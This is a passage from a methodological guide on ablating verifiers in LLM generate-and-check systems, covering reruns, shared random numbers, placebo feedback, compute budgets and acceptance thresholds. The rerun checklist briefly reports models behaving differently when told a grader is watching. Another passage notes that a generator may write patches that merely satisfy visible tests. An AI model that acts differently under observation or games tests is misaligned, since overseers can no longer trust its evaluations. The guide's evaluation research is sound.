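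If the verifier accepts the draft, both arms release the same patch and the case adds no noise. In the team's example, the verifier accepts 138 drafts, so all the differences come from the other 62 reports. If all reports are equally hard and the system allows one retry, the full arm gains a correct patch on about 30 of those 62 and loses one on about five, for the net gain of 25 calculated earlier. Two independent reruns would show the same expected gain, but the arms would differ on about 74 reports, compared with 35 when they share drafts.

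Branching also works later in a loop. Models that fail to meet a requirement often start repeating their earlier drafts, and Jiang and colleagues tested whether the conversation history was the cause. They took cases where a model had begun to repeat itself and continued each one twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback. Both branches had the same settings and the same number of revisions left. In the 83 cases with Llama 3.1 8B, removing the history made the next draft 42.2 percentage points more likely to be new, but final success rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. Comparing only the first step after the branch would therefore overestimate the benefit, so a team should follow both branches to the end.

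In 209 of the same study's continuations without history, the model had repeated itself at its first revision, so deleting the history recreated the exact prompt that had already failed. The model wrote the same text again in 199 of those cases. If a retry starts from the original prompt and the generator always picks the most probable token, the verifier will mostly receive the draft it has just rejected.

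Like replay, branching can't measure the verifier's effect on the first draft, because both arms share that draft. If the generator's prompt mentions the verifier, any improvement this causes in the draft also benefits the removal arm.

### Sharing random numbers

Coupled token generation reduces the noise of a rerun but lets each arm write its own drafts. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random. One way to pick is to add a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and choose the token with the highest total. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving two models the same random numbers at every step. The models then pick the same token if they assign the same probabilities, and usually even if the probabilities differ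 slightly.

Sharing the numbers does not change how often each model is right on average, only how often both are right on the same cases. For two models with scores R and R′, each 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one,

variance of R − R′ with independent numbers = variance of R − R′ with shared numbers + 2 × covariance of R and R′ with shared numbers.

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose a generator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time with one prompt and 75% with another. With independent random numbers, the results differ in 40% of attempts. With shared random numbers, the better prompt succeeds whenever the other does, so the results differ in only 5%. The average difference is five percentage points either way, but its variance per attempt falls from 0.40 to 0.05, so an equally reliable estimate needs only about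 an eighth as many attempts.

The reduction was smaller in practice. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, on computer science questions. The reduction reached 75% for more closely related models, but there was almost none for very different ones. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports that reusing seeds in economic simulations likewise helps only if the paired outcomes are positively correlated.

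Coupling should work well in a verifier ablation, since both arms use the same generator. If their prompts are also identical, the first drafts will be the same, and coupling amounts to sharing a stored draft. Coupling is most useful when the prompts differ a little, for example because only one mentions a check, since the drafts can then reflect that difference without also differing by chance. The benefit probably shrinks for long drafts, because the texts diverge after the first different token.

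The random numbers also have to stay aligned between the two arms. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains, using simulated epidemics, that an extra infection in one scenario uses up random numbers and shifts all the later draws. A verifier call or a retry can do the same. The team can avoid this by giving every model call its own seed, based on the case, the component and the attempt number.

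Coupling requires access to the next-token probabilities and control over the random draw. A company can arrange this for its own models, but an outside customer of a hosted model usually can't. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that not every service accepts a seed, and that outputs may still vary slightly with one because of factors such as server scheduling. Coupling also has no effect if the model always picks the most probable token, as *Cord* (2026) points out, because there is no random draw to share. With a hosted model, the practical alternative is to store the first draft and branch from it.

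### A checklist for reruns

- Fix the model versions. Request a dated version where the provider offers one, and log the name that comes back with each response. A log can still be ambiguous: in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), a request for "mistral-large-latest" returned only that same label, which doesn't identify the version. Set the temperature explicitly if the service allows it, because defaults differ between providers and may change over time, as *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) notes.

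- Start every run from a fresh state. Restore the files and databases, clear the agent's memory and any cached answers, and open a new conversation. The experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested how thoroughly an AI reviewer checks drafts, used 540 separate, isolated sessions for its agents.

- Interleave the arms in random order. If the full arm runs on Monday and the removal arm on Tuesday, a model update or a slow server on Tuesday will look like an effect of the verifier. For each bug report, run both arms close together and choose at random which goes first.

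- Keep the prompts identical except for the switch, and try more than one wording if the switch is itself a piece of text. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes a test of whether models judged cases better when a paragraph told them that they were individually responsible. For GPT-4.1 Mini, one wording improved a combined measure of detections and false alarms by 9.3 percentage points, while two others with much the same content improved it by only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

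- Give no hint that an experiment is under way. In tests of 35 models with harmful requests, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that telling a model that a grader would assess its response, or that the situation was real, lowered average compliance by about five points, and by as much as 44.3 points for one model. File names and settings can give the experiment away too, as in Moutesidis's security agent, which could read that its verification stage was off. The verifier needs the same protection, because the reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when its prompt gave a higher error rate. A prompt that mentions the verifier in normal use can keep that sentence in the full arm.

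- Test that the switch turns the verifier off completely. Before the main run, insert a few drafts that the verifier always rejects and confirm that the removal arm releases them. Then search the removal arm's logs for verifier calls, saved verdicts and old criticism in the generator's prompt. If the verifier also runs tests or formats the output, decide in advance whether the removal arm should keep those functions.

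## What takes the verifier's place in the comparison arm

The instruction to remove the verifier is incomplete, because it doesn't say what should happen to the drafts that the verifier would have rejected. The system could release them all, withhold some by another rule or write new ones. Each choice tests a different explanation for the full system's advantage:

| Comparison arm | Explanation it tests |
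|---|---|
| Release every draft | The generator does just as well alone |
| Reject at random, as often as the verifier does | Any rule that withheld as many drafts would do as well |
| Retry without criticism | The gain comes from extra attempts |
| Retry with empty or mismatched feedback | The gain comes from the request to revise or from a longer prompt |
| Let the verifier's model solve the case alone | The verifier's model is simply better at the task |
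| Spend the verifier's budget on more generation | Any use of the extra computation would do as well |

Few teams need all six. A verifier that only accepts or withholds drafts sends back no criticism, so there is no criticism to test.

### Releasing or rejecting without judgement

Releasing every draft is the right comparison if the software team would ship unchecked patches without the verifier. It releases 140 correct patches and 60 wrong ones, compared with 126 correct and 12 wrong when the verifier filters them.

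Some systems fail on many tasks without their verifier, however. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes a group of agents that research a topic and write an illustrated report. When the researchers removed the verifier, 14 of 100 tasks failed during planning because of parsing errors, repetitive output or incorrect tool calls, and another 18 failed during the research stage. The 68 completed reports had less valid citations and more factual errors than those of the full system. Removing the verifier caused the 32 failures, but they are weak evidence about its judgement, since a short program might catch a malformed tool call just as well. A better removal arm would include such a program. It would also yield reports on more of the tasks, which matters because the ones that failed may have been the hardest.

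To reject at random, the team can shuffle the verifier's stored verdicts among the 200 drafts. Every shuffle releases 138 patches, on average 97 correct and 41 wrong, so precision stays at 70%. The real verdicts also released 138 patches, but 126 were correct, so the verifier's judgement accounts for about 29 of the correct patches. Luck is not a plausible explanation for this difference, because most shuffles would release between 91 and 103 correct patches.

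Even with retries, random rejection never beats releasing every draft. Suppose a random rule accepts 69% of drafts, as the verifier does, and the system allows one retry. Coverage rises to 90.4%, the same as with the verifier, but correct yield reaches only 63.3% instead of 82.5%. Unlimited retries would bring correct yield to 70%, the same as the generator achieves without checks.

The team can make this arm stricter by shuffling verdicts only among similar drafts. If the verifier mostly withholds long patches, and long patches are more often wrong, shuffling within each length group preserves that pattern. A limit on patch length could replace a verifier that does no better than this. Some model judges fail even the simpler test, which doesn't group similar drafts. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small models that write code, found that a model judging its own work did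 no better than random selection.

### Second attempts, with and without criticism

For a verifier that sends back criticism, one comparison arm keeps the verdicts but deletes the reasons, so the generator tries again without learning what was wrong. In the team's example, the generator alone produces 140 correct patches, and one such retry brings the total to 165. If the system with criticism delivered 172, the verifier would have added 32 correct patches, 25 through its verdicts and the second attempt and seven through its criticism.

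Feedback doesn't always beat a fresh attempt. *Falsification, Not Exposure* compared several kinds of feedback on failed programs with blind resampling, in which the model simply writes new programs, and gave each method the same output budget. No kind of feedback solved more problems than blind resampling. Feedback that combined the old code with facts from running it solved the same number of problems, but a different set. This could mean the facts help with particular problems, but two rounds of blind resampling would also solve different sets.

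A request to revise can change a draft even if the request contains no information. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o proposed follow-up ideas in 150 research contexts and revised each one twice. The model received feedback based on an embedding map, which places similar texts close together. For example, it might be told to take a bigger step. A neutral arm asked for revisions without this guidance. Feedback on distance lengthened the steps by about 0.04 more than neutral revision did, measured on the map's similarity scale. But no kind of feedback changed the direction of the ideas more than neutral revision did. Even when the feedback scored each idea by its similarity to the research that actually came next, the ideas turned slightly less toward that research than they did with neutral revision.

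A more convincing placebo looks like real feedback. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses one with models that write test inputs to expose faults in programs. The real feedback lists earlier inputs and the faults each one detected. The placebo has the same template, amount of history and number of detected faults, but it pairs inputs with faults at random. Both arms make the same number of model calls. Some replies are unusable, so the researchers repeated their analysis with equal numbers of valid outputs from each arm.

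The team could build a similar placebo by sending the generator criticism of a patch for a different bug. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, tested this kind of placebo on debates among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B by replacing each message with one about a different question. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy was 56.7% with the real messages and 55.0% with the mismatched ones. On a task that gave each copy different evidence, accuracy was lower with the real messages (18.2%) than with the mismatched ones (24.8%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so the real messages seem to have led the copies toward wrong answers.

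Mismatched criticism can also mislead the generator, which makes real criticism look useful even when it is worthless. An empty comment, such as a plain request to check the work again, is less likely to mislead the generator, but it makes the prompt shorter than real criticism would. If real criticism beats both, the improvement probably isn't due to either the longer prompt or a harmful placebo.

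### When the reviewer could have solved the case alone

When a verifier rewrites drafts, some of the gain may come from its model solving the problem afresh. To measure how much, Ning and colleagues used four conditions:

- x₁: the generator answers the question directly.
- x₂: the reviewer sees the question and the generator's draft, looks for errors and gives its own best answer.
- x₃: the reviewer sees only the question and answers it with the same prompt as the generator in x₁.
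- x₄: the reviewer gets the same prompt as in x₂, but with an empty draft in place of the real one.

With each symbol standing for the accuracy in that condition, the total gain from review is

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄).

The re-solving effect, x₃ − x₁, is how much better the reviewer does than the generator when both work alone. The scaffold effect, x₄ − x₃, is the gain from the review prompt and the form of a draft. The content effect, x₂ − x₄, is the gain from what the generator wrote. The three effects add up to x₂ − x₁ for any four numbers, because x₃ and x₄ cancel out, so the equation doesn't assume that the effects are independent.

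The researchers wrote empty, or null, drafts that had the right format but no content, because an answer to another question might contain something useful by accident. For multiple-choice questions, the null draft gives two vague reasons and a letter that a fixed rule assigns without regard to the answer. For programming problems, it is a valid Python function or program that does nothing. The multiple-choice version isn't perfectly neutral, because its letter is usually wrong.

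Ning and colleagues tested two pairs of models on three benchmarks: 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, 451 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and 1,054 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They ran each pair with the weaker model as generator and then reversed the roles. In the table, "Lite" is Gemini Flash Lite and "Flash" is the stronger Gemini Flash. The three effects are in percentage points.

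| Benchmark | Generator → reviewer | Generator alone | After review | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 79.3% | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini → Flash | 33.3% | 87.4% | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE | Lite → GPT-5-mini | 12.6% | 20.2% | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE | GPT-4o-mini → Flash | 11.3% | 37.5% | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
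| LiveCodeBench | Lite → GPT-5-mini | 50.6% | 83.9% | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini → Flash | 28.5% | 78.1% | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |
| GPQA, reversed | GPT-5-mini → Lite | 77.3% | 72.2% | −14.6 | −5.1 | +14.6 |
| GPQA, reversed | Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 89.9% | 57.6% | −55.6 | −3.5 | +26.8 |
| HLE, reversed | GPT-5-mini → Lite | 18.0% | 16.4% | −3.8 | −0.7 | +2.9 |
| HLE, reversed | Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 22.0% | −30.6 | −1.1 | +12.0 |
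| LiveCodeBench, reversed | GPT-5-mini → Lite | 59.5% | 64.6% | −7.3 | +9.2 | +3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, reversed | Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 51.6% | −15.6 | −1.7 | +25.1 |

On the multiple-choice questions, most of the gain from a stronger reviewer came from re-solving the questions. Review by Gemini Flash raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GPQA by 54 points, but Gemini Flash scored 89.9% without any draft, slightly more than it did as a reviewer. None of the four content effects with a weaker generator was statistically significant. Review also replaced many right answers with wrong ones, which total accuracy doesn't show. On HLE, GPT-5-mini corrected 71 of Flash Lite's wrong answers but overturned 37 of its 57 right ones, although some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses.

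In programming, by contrast, both reviewers did significantly worse with a weak model's code than with an empty function. GPT-5-mini solved 61.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems when it worked alone, 87.0% when it reviewed an empty function and 83.9% when it reviewed a real draft. The gap between the two review conditions grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviewer keeps repairing a poor program when it should start again.

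The large scaffold effect is harder to interpret, because x₄ differs from x₃ in both the prompt and the presence of a stub. A more generic stub, without even the right function name, gave almost the same accuracy, so the details of the stub matter little. The wording of the review prompt may account for most of the effect, perhaps by leading the model to reason for longer. If so, a better prompt would give the generator much of the gain without a second model, and the solo arm in this experiment was too weak. The team should therefore try more than one prompt when it tests the verifier's model alone.

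With the roles reversed, the content effect was positive in all six comparisons and significant in five. This shows that a good draft helps a weak reviewer, but not that the reviewer improves the draft. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini's review lowered Gemini Flash's accuracy from 89.9% to 57.6%. On LiveCodeBench, however, the weaker reviewers improved the drafts. GPT-4o-mini solved only 28.2% of the problems alone but raised Gemini Flash's score from 43.7% to 51.6%, so the gain can't come entirely from the reviewer re-solving the problems. But Gemini Flash solved 86.0% with the review prompt and an empty function, so changing its prompt would have helped far more than adding the reviewer.

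### Giving both arms the same budget

A verifier takes time and money that the system could spend on generation. For questions with short answers, the usual alternative is a majority vote, in which the generator answers several times and the system releases the most common answer. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports results for both methods on the MATH benchmark. A single answer was right 30.6% of the time. Using a verifier to choose among 64 answers raised accuracy by nearly 12 points, to 42.4%, but a majority vote over 64 answers reached 44.6%. Accuracy rose to 51.8% when the same verifier scored partial solutions during the search and the system continued only the best ones.

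Voting on patches is harder because two good patches rarely match word for word. The team could instead choose the patch most similar to the others, or group patches by how they behave on a set of inputs.

Even a comparison with equal numbers of answers may favour the verifier, because it ignores the cost of checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, S solutions with V checks each cost

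C = S(1 + λV),

where one unit is the cost of a solution. With λ = 2, eight solutions with 32 checks each cost as much as 520 unchecked solutions. Llama 3.1 8B with 32 checks per solution matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions, so the verifier seemed efficient. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the checks, the system with a verifier needed eight times as much computation to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

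The verifier beat voting at high budgets because voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, while a good verifier could still pick out a rare correct one. It helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%. Training the model to verify also cut the computation needed by a factor of up to 16 compared with prompting alone. The final gains are uncertain because the MATH experiments used only 128 problems, so a 3.8% gain is at most about five problems. The models are also old, and a better verifier could overtake voting at a much lower budget.

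The two arms can differ in more than computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to record for both: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to external tools and verifiers. An experiment is unlikely to match all six. The ablation in *VETR*, for example, left total computation unmatched. Switching off the refinement stage with a Qwen model raised one error measure from 0.26 to 2.99, and some of that increase may come from losing the extra repairs that the stage could run.

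Experimenters do not need to match resources exactly if they use a directional rule. Before seeing any results, they declare which resources the comparison covers. If the full system beats an arm that used at least as much of every declared resource, it has a real advantage over that arm. If an arm that used no more of any declared resource does at least as well as the full system, the full system has no gain over the best use of the same budget. Any other result leaves the question open.

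With one retry, the team's system averages 1.31 drafts and 1.31 checks per case. If a check takes as much computation as a draft, the total is equivalent to 2.62 drafts. If the cases were yes-or-no questions, the comparison arm could use a majority vote of three independent answers. With each answer 70% likely to be right, the vote would be right 78.4% of the time. The verifier's correct yield is 82.5%, and it uses less computation, so it has the advantage when computation is the only declared resource. But the three answers can be generated in parallel, while drafts and checks must run in sequence. If elapsed time is also a declared resource, the comparison is undetermined.

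The rule can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In one of the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. A simple vote on the agents' first answers, before any debate, averaged 74.7%. The apparent gain from debate disappears when it is compared with this vote, which needs less compute because it uses only the first part of the same run.

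The full audit covers 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. Among those compared with both a single greedy pass and a baseline with several samples, 123 beat the greedy pass, in which a model answers once and always picks the most probable token. Of those 123 gains, 53 vanished against the baseline with several samples. Only 15 of the 53 had been large enough to distinguish from chance, so better baselines don't fully explain why the gains vanished. By the directional rule, 356 configurations were not ahead of a suitable baseline, 51 were ahead and 109 were undetermined. These figures don't show how often multi-agent systems help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and the selection was not systematic.

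*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts, with the maximum number of tokens for intermediate reasoning held fixed. One design, the ensemble, resembles a generator with a verifier because several workers answer and a judge selects the best answer. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two benchmarks.

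| Reasoning-token limit | Single agent | Debate | Ensemble with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, none of the systems had room for useful reasoning. At 1,000, the single agent led clearly, probably because dividing the budget left each worker in the ensemble with too few tokens. At 10,000, the judge made almost no difference. However, some models stopped well before the limit, so actual token use was not always equal.

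Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see and M the messages that other agents write from C. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Rewriting the context as messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that used its whole context perfectly would therefore gain nothing from the messages. Real models do not. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a chain of agents did better than the single agent. Whether a second agent helps a real model is thus an empirical question, even if it sees nothing new.

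### Verifiers with tools or evidence of their own

The most important objection to these comparisons is that many verifiers get new information. A verifier may run a patch against tests that the generator never saw, or look up a fact in a database. More samples from the generator can't supply that information, and Tran and Kiela left tools out of their study. Running a program can also help when both the program and its input are already known. The result isn't strictly new information, since it follows from the code, but models often can't work it out reliably, and running the program is quick and exact.

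Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts that an external verifier may be one of the few real sources of gain, along with models that make different mistakes and evidence that is split between agents. The PACE rules therefore require giving any verifier or tool to both arms. This is right for measuring what the second agent adds, but it would hide the tool's value if the tool is the main reason for having a verifier. The team can measure the two effects separately with three arms: a generator without the tests, a generator that can run the tests itself, and a generator with a separate verifier that runs them. The difference between the first two arms measures the value of the tests, and any further improvement in the third comes from the separate verifier. However, a generator with access to the tests may write patches that merely satisfy them, so keeping the tests hidden could be part of what makes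 the verifier useful.

The same reasoning applies when evidence is split between agents. In the task where five copies of Llama each saw part of the evidence, debate scored 18.2%, while a vote among 30 isolated attempts used about the same number of tokens and scored 1.0%. But a single call that included all the evidence scored 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the tokens. If the verifier has a document that the generator lacks, the team should also test a generator that has the document.

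Some gains don't depend on new information or a larger budget. The verifier in *AgentV-RL* (2026) checks a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion. Even without tools, it did significantly better than the base model, and tools improved it further. The system in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) builds practice websites for agents and uses several verifiers to check that the tasks on them are feasible. Coordinated checks raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4% while using nearly the same number of tokens as a single verifier.

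### When the parts of a system interact

All the arms so far change the verifier and leave the rest of the system in place. The result can mislead if another part catches some of the same errors. Suppose the team's verifier and a code scanner each stop 45 of the 60 wrong patches, and 40 of these are the same. With both in place, ten wrong patches get through. Removing either one lets through only five more, so each seems to contribute little, but removing both lets through 50 more. A two-by-two factorial experiment, which runs all four combinations, would reveal the overlap.

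*OpenSkill* (2026), a system that writes strategies for agents, shows a milder version of this. Its basic form scored 74.5% on a social reasoning task. Adding only a search for outside knowledge raised the score to 80.6%, and adding only a verifier raised it to 80.8%. The search alone produces most of the full system's gain, so removing the verifier from the full system must lower the score by less than the 6.3 points the verifier adds by itself.

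Parts that depend on one another cause the opposite problem. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks. One component specifies the available evidence, one supplies the rules of the domain, and one turns both into verdicts. On a dialogue benchmark, the full system scored 0.787 for agreement with the correct verdicts, and a plain coding agent scored 0.563. Without the component that produces verdicts, the system's score dropped to 0.250, far below the plain agent's, because it wrote more checks and rejected more correct solutions. The losses from removing each component in turn add up to 0.913, about four times the full system's lead of 0.224 over the plain agent, so they can't be shares of that lead.

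A central objection that Lyu and colleagues raise to removing one agent at a time is that the agents' effects are not additive. Their alternative, CAM, corrupts parts of the agents' outputs instead. They divided the intermediate work of MetaGPT, a multi-agent coding system, into 12 features, such as the problem statement, the data structures and the choice of programming language. For problems the system had solved, they had a language model replace one feature with a plausible but wrong version and checked whether the final code still worked. They then corrupted two or more features together and recorded each minimal combination that caused a failure.

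Of the minimal combinations that included the problem statement, 97.1% contained nothing else. The programming language caused failure alone in 21.2% of its combinations and only together with other errors in the remaining 78.8%, so testing it alone would miss most of the ways in which it matters. CAM's rankings of the features agreed well with those of human annotators, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.91. But CAM measures sensitivity to errors, which is not quite the same as the benefit of having a feature. With GPT-4o-mini, leaving out the two least important features slightly improved the results on three of four benchmarks, while leaving out eight made them worse on all four.

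This kind of analysis requires a new run of the whole system for each combination of features, and twelve features have 1,585 combinations of one to five. Lyu and colleagues allowed at most 100 runs per problem and used earlier runs to decide which combinations to skip. A team with one verifier can test it only in combination with the parts most likely to overlap with its function or depend on its verdicts, such as the test suite and the retry loop.

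## Acceptance rules and thresholds

An acceptance rule determines whether a verifier's verdict leads to a release, a retry or a refusal. Two teams can run the same generator and verifier on the same cases and still measure different contributions if one releases a draft when the verifier times out and the other withholds it. A team should therefore write out its acceptance rule in full before it runs either arm of the ablation.

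### A complete rule

This rule would suit the software team if it allows one retry. The comments mark which lines both arms share and which belong to the verifier.

```
for attempt in 1 to 2:                                   # both
    draft = generate(report, limit = 10 min)             # both
    if generator crashed or timed out: next attempt      # both
    if patch does not apply or compile: next attempt     # both

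    verdict = verify(report, draft, limit = 5 min)       # verifier
    if verdict is UNREADABLE or TIMEOUT:                 # verifier
        verdict = verify(report, draft, limit = 5 min)   # verifier

    if verdict is PASS: release draft, stop              # verifier
    if verdict is UNDECIDED: send to engineer, stop      # verifier
    otherwise (FAIL, UNREADABLE, TIMEOUT): next attempt  # verifier

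withhold the case and log the last failure               # both
```

An unreadable reply usually gives no information about the patch, so the system asks the verifier once more before giving up on the draft. UNDECIDED means that the verifier replied properly but couldn't judge the patch, perhaps because no test covers the changed behaviour. A new patch would not supply the missing test, so the case goes to an engineer.

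If a patch sends the program into an endless loop and the tests never finish, the verifier should return FAIL. A timeout caused by a slow model server is not a reason to reject the patch. The team should log the two kinds of timeout separately and count the cost of both. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing repeated verifier calls, charges malformed and timed-out calls to the same budget as successful ones.

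The last line of the rule also affects the result. Even if no call fails, about 19 of the 200 bug reports will end with two rejected patches. Withholding these patches gives the precision of 91.3% and correct yield of 82.5% calculated earlier for one retry. Releasing the second patch instead would raise coverage from 90.4% to 100%, but only 23% of the extra patches would be correct, so precision and correct yield would both be 84.7%.

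### What the removal arm keeps

Deleting the verifier's lines and releasing the first usable draft leaves this:

```
for attempt in 1 to 2:
    draft = generate(report, limit = 10 min)
    if generator crashed or timed out: next attempt
    if patch does not apply or compile: next attempt
    release draft, stop

withhold the case and log the last failure
```

The removal arm still has two attempts, but it uses the second only when the first produces nothing usable. If the generator crashes on 5% of first attempts and only the full arm retries after a crash, the full arm gains about seven correct patches per 200 reports without any help from the verifier.

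The format checks stay for the same reason. A compiler can catch a patch that doesn't compile, so the verifier should get no credit for rejecting it.

Time limits should be equal in both arms too. If the team allows 20 minutes per bug report in total, the full arm will hit the limit more often because checking takes time. Cases lost to the limit are part of the verifier's effect, and giving the full arm extra time would hide them.

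### Unreadable and undecided verdicts

With one draft per case, the team's verifier accepted 126 correct patches and 12 wrong ones, and the system withheld the other 62. Suppose the verifier's reply broke off before the verdict for 20 of those 62 patches, of which eight were correct and 12 wrong. The system withheld these 20 because it treated unreadable verdicts as rejections. The table compares that rule with two others.

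| Unreadable verdict counts as | Correct released | Wrong released | Precision | Coverage | Correct yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 126 | 12 | 91.3% | 69.0% | 63.0% |
| Acceptance | 134 | 24 | 84.8% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| Reason to ask again | 133.6 | 15 | 89.9% | 74.3% | 66.8% |

Counting the 20 patches as accepted reduces the verifier's apparent gain in precision from 21.3 to 14.8 percentage points and the number of correct patches lost from 14 to six. The verifier's replies are the same under both rules. Accepting the 20 patches makes sense only if a wrong patch does less than two thirds as much harm as a correct one does good.

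Asking the verifier again recovers nearly all the correct patches and lets through only three more wrong ones. This assumes that every second reply is readable and that the verifier is as accurate on these 20 patches as on the rest. That may be too optimistic, since replies are more likely to break off when patches are long and difficult.

Verifiers that are programs also fail in this way. In *VerifierBench*, Yin and colleagues record a missing program, crash, timeout or malformed output as no valid decision, and give it no credit whether the solution is right or wrong. Programs from the 19 models returned valid decisions on 88.2% to 99.9% of test cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro's programs gave no decision on 244 of 1,566 valid solutions and 300 of 3,427 invalid ones. If such programs checked a generator with p = 0.7, counting missing decisions as rejections would give about 94% precision and 48%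 coverage, while counting them as acceptances would give about 91% precision and 61% coverage.

Some verifiers accept by default without their users knowing. Yin and colleagues dropped 35 tasks because the original benchmark's program counted skipped tests as passes. In another task, a browser that failed to start or timed out counted as proof that a web page contained no harmful script. Bugs like these are easy to miss because the log shows an ordinary PASS. Other verifiers catch an internal error and return FAIL, which makes a breakdown look like a real rejection. A team can check for both problems by breaking the verifier's tools on a few drafts and reading the verdicts.

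It is also misleading to leave undecided cases out of the score. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that check the references in scientific papers for invented works and wrong details. The researchers' own tool, bibtex-updater, gave no verdict on 14% of the references:

| Undecided references | Bad references rejected | Valid references rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
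| Counted as acceptances | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Counted as rejections | 98.7% | 14.0% |

Leaving out unsettled references makes the tool look strict with bad references and lenient with valid ones, but no rule that must accept or reject every reference achieves both. Adding a second verifier may come close. When the tool passed its unsettled references to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair rejected 99.0% of the bad references and 3.7% of the valid ones. Kim and colleagues treat this performance as an upper bound because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark.

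### Thresholds and the risk-coverage curve

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, and the system releases a draft if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and always reduces coverage or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the team's verifier scores each patch from 0 to 1, and that its verdicts so far came from a threshold of 0.5:

| Threshold | Correct released | Wrong released | Coverage | Risk | Correct patches lost per wrong patch stopped |
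|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 60 | 100% | 30.0% | – |
| 0.3 | 136 | 30 | 83% | 18.1% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 12 | 69% | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 98 | 4 | 51% | 3.9% | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 25.5% | 2.0% | 16 |

Risk is the share of released outputs that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. The last column compares each threshold with the one in the row above, which helps the team choose between them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 blocks eight wrong patches but also 28 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong patch does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

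The team should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure its effect on another. Suppose it wants a risk of at most 4% and picks 0.7 from this table. Two more wrong patches above 0.7 would have raised the risk to 5.8%, and the team would have picked a higher threshold. It chose 0.7 partly because of luck that won't carry over to new bug reports. Hu and colleagues therefore fix the threshold on calibration cases before they score the held-out ones. Iyengar uses half of the tasks for calibration and the other half for scoring.

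The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Iyengar used calibration data and the success formula to choose thresholds for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. The plan used no filter with one attempt per bug, a lenient threshold with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more. If the filter rejects a correct patch, an agent with many attempts probably has another, but an agent with one attempt doesn't. On average, a fixed threshold of 0.5 solved 2.6 percentage points fewer bugs than the best choice in hindsight, while the calibrated plan solved 0.33 points fewer.

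A new generator may need a new threshold. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on wrong mathematical answers from a weaker and a stronger Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the stronger generator more often. After he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would produce. False acceptances therefore rise with stronger generators partly because all their answers score higher, right or wrong. A test suite that returns only pass or fail can't be adjusted in this way.

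### Comparing systems at equal coverage

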